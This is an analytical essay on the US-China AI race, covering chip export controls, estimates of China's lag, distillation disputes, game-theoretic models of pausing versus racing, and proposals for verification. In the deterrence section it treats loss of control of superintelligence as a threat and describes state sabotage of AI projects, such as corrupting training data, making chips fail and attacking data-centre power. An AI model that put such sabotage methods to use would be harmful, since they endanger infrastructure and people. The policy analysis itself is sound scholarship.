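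The Trump administration never enforced that rule. It loosened chip controls in 2025, and Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the commerce secretary. Late that year Trump allowed the American company Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules because the seller shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

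On 16 November 2026 the department closed much of this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is very little by the standards of frontier developers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence.

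Officials will review applications under the rule case by case, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out, so a later administration could approve many of them without changing the text. The rule also formally ended the Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

There is good evidence that a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but bans on chip shipments were. Critics, including Wright in *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets*, written on behalf of an American business coalition, reply that the controls risk encouraging China to build a complete industry of its own. Bessent's remark that China had ordered few H200s while trying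 to build its own chips fits this view. Anthropic answers that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and so gains commercially if they lack chips, while Nvidia gains by selling to them.

China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Washington's fear that Beijing will restrict rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

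### How large the lead is

Most estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* gives two official American figures, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives its own estimate. The research group Epoch AI has measured how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the most advanced models.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Estimated lag |
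|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | 2025 | 3 to 6 months |
| US Commerce Department, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, for open models | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | at least several months |
| ChinaTalk | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures do not all measure the same thing. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed. American developers test models for months before releasing them. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said in August 2026 that he would not be surprised if Chinese models began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

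The gap may be so small partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In September 2026 the American government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of such copying, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's government says the accusations are unfounded. The two countries have not agreed on what counts as improper distillation or how to gather evidence of it.

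ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind someone else. Chinese laboratories can also adopt methods that American ones have already shown to work, read their research and perhaps steal their secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, so following the leader would cut the gap by about seven months, or half.

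### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it for alignment work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not want the slowdown to let Beijing overtake. At the current size of the lead, it is hard to slow down and stay ahead. If the United States stopped for a year and China kept its pace, a lead of seven months would become a deficit of five. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The United States could then stop for a year and still be level with China or up to 12 months ahead.

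If American developers slowed down, however, China might slow down too. ChinaTalk points out that if American developers held back each new model for six months, Chinese laboratories would have about six months' fewer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American developers' computing power would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States can be more cautious than supporters of racing usually assume. But holding back releases does not slow the development of dangerous systems inside a company, where loss of control could begin.

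Racing to gain a lead also reduces the time for safety research before the lead can provide any extra. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a country that doubles its speed of development by racing gives safety researchers half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs very capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so a month of research near the end is worth more than a month now. This is a reasonable argument for moving fast early and slowing down late, but it works only if the leader recognises when the late stage has begun and can stop.

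Anthropic warns that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate and companies quicker to release untested models, which is consistent with the *D*/*e* rule. But export controls have so far held China back without putting it out of the race, and a hostile state that is behind but still competing may gamble, as in the GovAI model.

Even if a lead allows a country to be cautious, the country may not choose to be. Bessent presented America's lead as protection against Chinese models and said nothing about using it to slow down, and Trump said that America needed only a strong president to keep AI safe. The Manhattan Project did not use its lead to slow down either.

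Another obstacle is that a national lead may not belong to any single company. If two American developers are equally advanced and seven months ahead of China, neither can spend a month on safety without falling behind the other. Amodei therefore proposes that developers in democratic countries agree on common limits, but he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The administration that would have to provide that support has dismissed his proposal.

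The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on other grounds. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but a government trying to protect a lead has strong reasons for secrecy.

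### Whether winning would be decisive

The case for taking great risks to win depends on the winner gaining a very large advantage. This usually means a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would bring one. If AI improved through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a wide lead.

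Such a gap would be hard to maintain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier, and that foreign intelligence services could steal a leading model's weights. They rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 would stop the most capable state attackers. A country that expected to lose everything could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, argues that even a huge economic and conventional military advantage would not let one nuclear power safely invade another. The attacker could never fully test a disarming strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons.

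Supporters of racing can reply that AI may soon speed up its own development. If each generation of models quickly builds a better one, a lead of a few months could grow to 15 levels before the rival catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. This is a strong reason not to start such a process, but it does not prove that a rival who started one would fail, and a government may fear even a modest chance of the rival succeeding.

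Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put their case into a payoff table. The version they attribute to supporters of racing is a prisoner's dilemma: each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They reduce the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. A country then gets 3 against a restrained rival whether or not it races, but racing against a rival that races gets it 1 instead of 0, so racing is never the worse choice in this table.

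Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, though they suggest that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a race between both countries might be worth less than 0, and holding back could be the better choice even against such a rival.

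A more modest argument is that staying ahead matters even if it does not bring world domination. Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finishing line, in which a lead of months can matter. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before the defenders had anything comparable. This is a good reason to invest in AI, protect model weights and repair vulnerable software, but a much weaker reason to risk losing control of AI, because a country that falls behind in such a contest can still recover.

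## The argument that "arms race" misdescribes the competition

People who argue for winning the AI race assume that there is one. Many scholars doubt this. They usually claim both that the competition between the United States and China lacks the features of an arms race and that calling it one leads governments to act as if it were. Either claim could be true without the other, since the label could be wrong without affecting anyone's conduct, or accurate and still make the rivalry worse.

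### A technology more like electricity than a missile

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. He thinks its civilian uses may matter more to national power in the long run than its military ones. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A country can keep up in weapons for a while and still lose this kind of competition badly.

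Scharre also looks at military spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That is far too little to make defence spending grow by more than 10 percent a year, the abnormal rate that Wallace's test requires. Rodriguez, summarising a later interview with Scharre, puts the share at roughly 1 percent and reports that Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition".

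The answer depends on which budget one measures. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. (This request evidently covers less than the $5 billion estimate, so the two figures do not show a trend.) But Wallace's test applies to whole military budgets, and it requires two states to accelerate their spending at the same time in response to each other. Ordinary modernisation, in its early years, also produces fast growth in one small part of a country's budget.

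The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that a leader's progress often speeds up its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which could also reason at length. Arbel and Tokson also see little to keep a first mover ahead commercially, since many customers switch between models based on cost and convenience.

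They concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and craft knowledge, while AI methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. But the best AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which complicates their argument. Rivals can learn the methods without being able to get the machines needed to use them on a large scale, and American export controls exploit that difference.

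Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would give a leader a permanent lead. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement, so rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The claim that AI has no finish line depends on this forecast.

*The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One* (Späth 2026), a study from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, finds two contests rather than one race. Open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months, so most governments can get AI that is good enough without building the best. Their real choice is whom to depend on. For the United States and China, however, Späth thinks coming first matters, and he agrees with those who see a race between them.

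### What China's government is trying to do

A race towards superintelligence needs at least two governments or companies that want to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States almost entirely created the story that China is in such a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race to AGI as one among companies, most of them American.

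Transformer's May 2026 article, which draws on a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, sets out the evidence on China's aims. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use rather than one decisive machine.

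The government's actions fit these documents. It has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led AGI programme would need to. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, which openly aims to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models are the way to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks a system must be able to act in the physical world.

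China's approach showed some signs of change by 2026. The Five-Year Plan released in March said that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which goes further than the AI+ Initiative but commits the government to little. Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

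"In public" matters here because a government chooses what its plans reveal, although a secret programme would probably still need more chips and electricity than a state could easily hide. China's reasons for holding back raise a more serious doubt. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with few advanced chips, less capital and a strong manufacturing base. If the chip shortage is one of the reasons, China's priorities might change once it ends.

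The evidence weakens the argument that the United States must rush because Beijing is already racing to build superintelligence. It does little to reassure American generals, who worry about what Chinese models can do as well as how Beijing intends to use them. A model built to run factories may also be able to break into a power grid.

### How talk of a race might start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early assessment of the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that competition can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. Rhetoric can do harm even before a second country joins in. A legislature that believes in a race may drop a safety law although no rival is close, and its speeches may persuade the supposed rival to start racing. But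 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh see the rhetoric as partly a response to real changes, such as companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced ambitions.

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. They think the metaphor creates a security dilemma where there was none, because each government's investment convinces the other that the race is real.

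*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues in several ways that "arms race" misdescribes the competition. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind who directs the project behind the anthology, says that leaders who believe in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or to help anyone else. She prefers the space race as a model, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a system of rules. Her example also suggests that the word "race" need not prevent agreement, since Washington and Moscow signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, while both governments and the newspapers were calling their rivalry a race.

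*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a similar loop between the two countries. American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and does not expect it to soften. His argument also suits Beijing, which wants the restrictions lifted. And the loop he describes is driven mainly by actions, since China has a reason to build its own chips once it cannot buy American ones, whatever American officials call their policy.

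### Evidence that the rhetoric changes anything

The effect of race talk is hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry itself. Talk and spending would rise together if the talk drove the spending, but also if both were responses to Chinese progress. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people describe AI, treats language both as a tool for justifying new investment and as a barometer of what the public and the elite already think.

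Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave officials the same facts about a rival, with and without the language of a race, and compared their decisions. Historians could also search government records for a policy that changed because of a rival's speech rather than its new model or weapon. Neither Transformer nor Arbel and Tokson offer such a test, so their case rests on testimony and the order of events.

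The most direct testimony comes from a Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, who said that the American AI Action Plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. The plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America who was present, recounted the remark to Transformer. Critics of the "arms race" label predict this kind of effect, but the remark is one person's impression, and the plan's policies may have contributed as well as its rhetoric.

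The testimony from Washington is stronger. Axios reported that senior Biden officials said privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. This suggests they believed in the race and were not just using it to persuade the public. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general concern about AI misuse turned into a fear of China reaching AGI first, and how export controls followed in October 2022. The belief came before the policy, but Chinese progress and new American models could have produced both.

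Some evidence also counts against a strong effect. Race language has accompanied opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to win the race, while Trump's advisers argued that America would win by getting the world, including China, to use its chips. The language therefore probably did not determine either policy. It also does not always persuade. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

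The use of race talk against regulation, which Abiri describes, goes back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. Transformer has its own interest in the subject, since its main funder also supported two of the research organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy.

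Overall, this is good evidence that race talk gives opponents of safeguards a useful argument, but weak evidence that it made either government race. The missile gap shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a build-up, but that belief was about the number of Soviet missiles, which is much more specific than the race metaphor.

### Why the competition may be dangerous under any name

Many people reply that the dispute over words changes little, because governments are already spending, restricting trade and planning as rivals. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. Armed forces are also using AI. According to Späth, the Pentagon's Maven system helped American planners select more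 than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, 20 people using it matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person team of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whatever the competition is called, an army that faces such a system has a strong reason to want one.

The reply is convincing that competition exists but less convincing about how intense it is. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd if it believes the first to build superintelligence will dominate the world. However, the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips suggests that the competition is intense.

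Scharre denies that there is an arms race but still worries about where the competition leads. He fears that each side will automate more of its military decisions to keep up with the other's speed, until commanders can no longer control a battle or easily end one. He also fears that militaries will field systems before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous effect on its rotors. That effect caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline. Pressures such as funding deadlines can therefore cause haste without a foreign rival, and they would remain even if people stopped calling the competition a "race".

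### Grace's argument that rushing can lose

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, made a different objection in Time in 2023. She argued that one side can in principle win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of a race to build AI that nobody can control may be the AI, in which case even the leading side loses by rushing. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

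Grace lists several factors that determine whether racing makes sense, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The RAND model omits the second factor, since its expected harm is the same whether one country races or both do. That is why, in the trust dilemma, a country facing a racing rival does better by racing too, getting 4 instead of 2. If a second racer added a further harm of 3, each country would get only 1 from a mutual race, while a country that held back against a racing rival would still get 2. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other country did. The same is true for any added harm above 2, the amount a country would otherwise gain by joining the race.

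This argument will not persuade a government that thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, and nobody has measured that risk. A government also has reason to race if its rival would probably cause a catastrophe on its own and the winner could stop it. Supporters of an American lead believe something close to this. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect its rival to see the danger, which makes both war and loss of control more likely.

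Grace also distinguishes the interests of the people who decide how fast to develop AI from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, but it can matter a lot to the researchers and investors involved. They may choose to move quickly even when their own country would be better off if they slowed down.

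## The argument that self-interest alone can restrain rival states

A government can hold back from a dangerous technology out of self-interest alone if it believes that the danger would reach its own territory and that racing makes it greater. Losing control of a superintelligence would be such a danger, since a system able to defeat foreign armies could also defeat the army of the state that built it. A government that fears this more than coming second has a selfish reason to stop, provided its rival stops too.

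Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, make this argument in a May 2026 preprint. They are answering critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence can never be in a state's own interest. The institute called for such a moratorium in October 2025.

### A simplified example

The example below simplifies their model and does not appear in the paper. Two equally capable states each choose to pause or to race. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that paused builds a safe system, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. If that happens, both states lose *C*. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

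Suppose the other state pauses. If the government also pauses, it has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If it races, it is certain to win but runs a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better only if *C* is below about 2.3, that is, if the government thinks a catastrophe is less than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good.

If the other state races, pausing means certain defeat with the same 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so it is worth −0.15*C*. Racing gives an even chance of winning and is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is therefore better by 0.425, however bad the catastrophe would be.

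| What the states do | Payoff to the first state if *C* = 1 | Payoff to the first state if *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first state races | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| Only the second state races | −0.15 | −0.6 |

With *C* at 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and with *C* at 4 it is a trust dilemma.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is to come second. If a safe loss is worth 0.5, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, pausing together is worth 0.75 and the threshold falls from 2.3 to about 0.67.

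### The four outcomes in the full model

Roussel and colleagues let the states differ in strength and let luck affect the result. The main quantities in their model are the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, the winner's advantage *W*, the cost *C* of an uncontrolled system, and technological uncertainty, σ. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. They model luck with the same formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but with 1/σ in place of decisiveness. Racing against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to a state's lead. If only one of two equal states races, it wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

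There are four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, each is willing to pause only if assured that the other will too, or the laggard races while the leader pauses. The following values of *C* come from setting *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the formulas.

| Capability gap | Both race | Both pause if each trusts the other | Only the laggard races | Both pause without assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
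| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the simplified example, no catastrophe is bad enough to make a state pause while its rival races, but here a harm above 8.9 is enough, even when the two states are equally matched. The results differ because a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and nobody loses control if it wins, so pausing reduces the danger even if the rival keeps racing.

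The bottom row weakens the case that self-interest will restrain both Washington and Beijing. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can pause while the laggard races and still win 62 percent of the time. But racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning to 38 percent, from 12 percent if both pause. If *C* is 2, this gives the laggard an incentive to race when the leader pauses. China is behind on most estimates, so it would be the state with that incentive.

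A leader could reduce the temptation by making second place more tolerable. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which the laggard stops racing drops from 3.6 to about 2.2. This is an argument for offering China a share of the benefits and some security, rather than isolating it until it gives up. But China's government would have to believe the offer, which the leader could withdraw after winning.

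### What the numbers leave out

These results depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 percent. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The model requires an estimate of how much danger a race adds compared with a pause, but the researchers estimated the danger of AI in general.

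In the simplified example, the threshold for *C* rises from 2.3 to 9 if the risk is 5 percent and to 49 if it is 1 percent, and it falls to 0.67 if the risk is 30 percent. Two governments that fear a catastrophe equally could make opposite choices because their scientists disagree about how likely it is. The full model also uses 0.15 for the speed a state gains by racing, although a large increase in risk might bring only a small gain in speed, or the reverse.

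The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and its system is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might last for decades without anyone building superintelligence, or end before researchers knew how to control it. If a 5 percent risk remained after a pause in the simplified example, racing would remain the better choice until *C* reached 3.75.

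Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty, σ, makes restraint easier, and they describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always builds superintelligence, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Their finding is close to the earlier result about decisiveness.

They also expect a moratorium to be harder with more players, and this holds in the simplified example. With five equal states, a state that pauses along with the others has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so racing is the better choice until *C* reaches about 4.3. Trust is also harder to build with more players. If each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent.

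Even in a rivalry between two states, neither is a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years and may favour policies that bring benefits before the next one. A president can lose an election by accepting a restraint that would benefit the country over twenty years.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma without assuming any particular level of risk. Supporters of an American superintelligence project believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of argument, then argue that a race under those conditions would endanger the state that won it.

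The rival is the first source of danger. If China's government believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before completion. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres, hoping that the war would stay small. In one war game about an AI race, the players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. (Players in a game do not have cities to lose, so real governments may be more careful.)

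Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the construction and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Spying adds to the problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing research and would have more reason to use force if it could not.

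A state that avoided a war would then have to control the AI system it had built. A decisive advantage would require that system to improve very rapidly, and control is hardest after such rapid improvement.

The final danger is to the winner's own political system, since whoever controlled the superintelligence could overpower the rest of the country. For a democracy, that would defeat the purpose of winning. The danger is less reliable as a deterrent to a particular leader, because a president or party secretary who expected to control the superintelligence might see that power as a benefit.

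The argument applies only to governments that expect a decisive advantage, not to those that want better drones and a stronger economy, and Katzke and Futerman say that the dominant American aim in 2024 was a general technological lead. They also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it otherwise. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would stop if it put the chance that China would build it below 10 percent.

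Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a trust dilemma. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint in their table from 3 to 5 because governments that are not racing can work together on safety. The payoff for racing alone stays at 3. The 5 is a judgement rather than a measurement. Leonard Dung has also co-written work with Roussel and Rendall, so the agreement among the three papers is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be.

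### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that self-interest can restrain rival states without trust. They expect rivals to hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that seems about to produce a superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause.

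The threat would have several levels. A state would begin by spying on the other side's developers. It could then sabotage a project secretly, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data or by making chips fail more often. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent. If sabotage failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a developer could do little to prevent this. Putting data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop a hacker or a disloyal employee.

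Sabotage could restrain even a government that worries little about losing control. With *C* at 1 in the simplified example, racing alone is worth 0.7 and pausing together is worth 0.5. If successful sabotage leaves the racing state with nothing, racing becomes the worse choice once sabotage succeeds more than about 29 percent of the time. Most objections start from the possibility of retaliation, which this calculation ignores.

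Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think secret sabotage may become harder as governments protect their leading projects and use AI to find security flaws. They note that even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks with large effects. If the milder methods stopped working, states would have only missile strikes left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals agree in advance what each level of attack means and build data centres far from cities, but neither measure would correct a false report about what a data centre contains.

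A threat of missile strikes may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. So the threat would be most credible very late, when an attacker would have little time left to act and more reason to panic.

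In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller raises the problem of attribution. A government can hardly punish an attack if it cannot prove who was responsible, so secret sabotage may be tempting even against projects that threaten nobody. Ordinary failures would also look suspicious, since large training runs often go wrong without sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether. They cannot tell whether it is riskier than a race, which could also lead to nuclear war, and they think a standoff might allow several years for safety research. They expect any standoff to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually allow a developer to surpass today's most advanced AI without a huge data centre that rivals could attack.

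### What inspectors could check

In a trust dilemma, pausing can be a government's better choice even if it is not certain that its rival is complying. Katzke and Futerman make this point in general terms and conclude that imperfect verification would be enough. In the simplified example, with *C* at 4, pausing is the better choice if the rival is at least 63 percent likely to pause. The required likelihood falls to 27 percent with *C* at 10, but rises to 94 percent with *C* at 2.5, just above the threshold. Verification can therefore leave a lot of doubt only if both sides already think a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat.

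Chips are the easiest thing to count because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. It recommends tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and smugglers. The same tools could also support an agreement between states.

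| Object of inspection | What could be checked | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences recording each sale and transfer, visits to count them, and signals showing which country a chip is in | Chips sold before the system began, or with disabled safeguards |
| Data centres | Satellite images of construction, power use, and cameras that reveal tampering | What the computers inside are doing |
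| Training runs | Limits on how many chips can connect, and special permission to switch from running models to training them | Training spread over many small sites |
| Research | Reports from auditors and whistleblowers | Better algorithms |

The time signals take to travel between a chip and several known points shows roughly where the chip is, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to identify the country but not the building. Chips could also require regular electronic permission to keep working, so that a smuggled one would eventually stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that these features would reduce smuggling without making it impossible. However, whoever issued the permissions would have power over the other side's computers, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept without some form of joint control.

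Inspecting a training run is harder because the inspector may learn too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using an AI inspector that would read the code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the limits. The paper calls this idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector.

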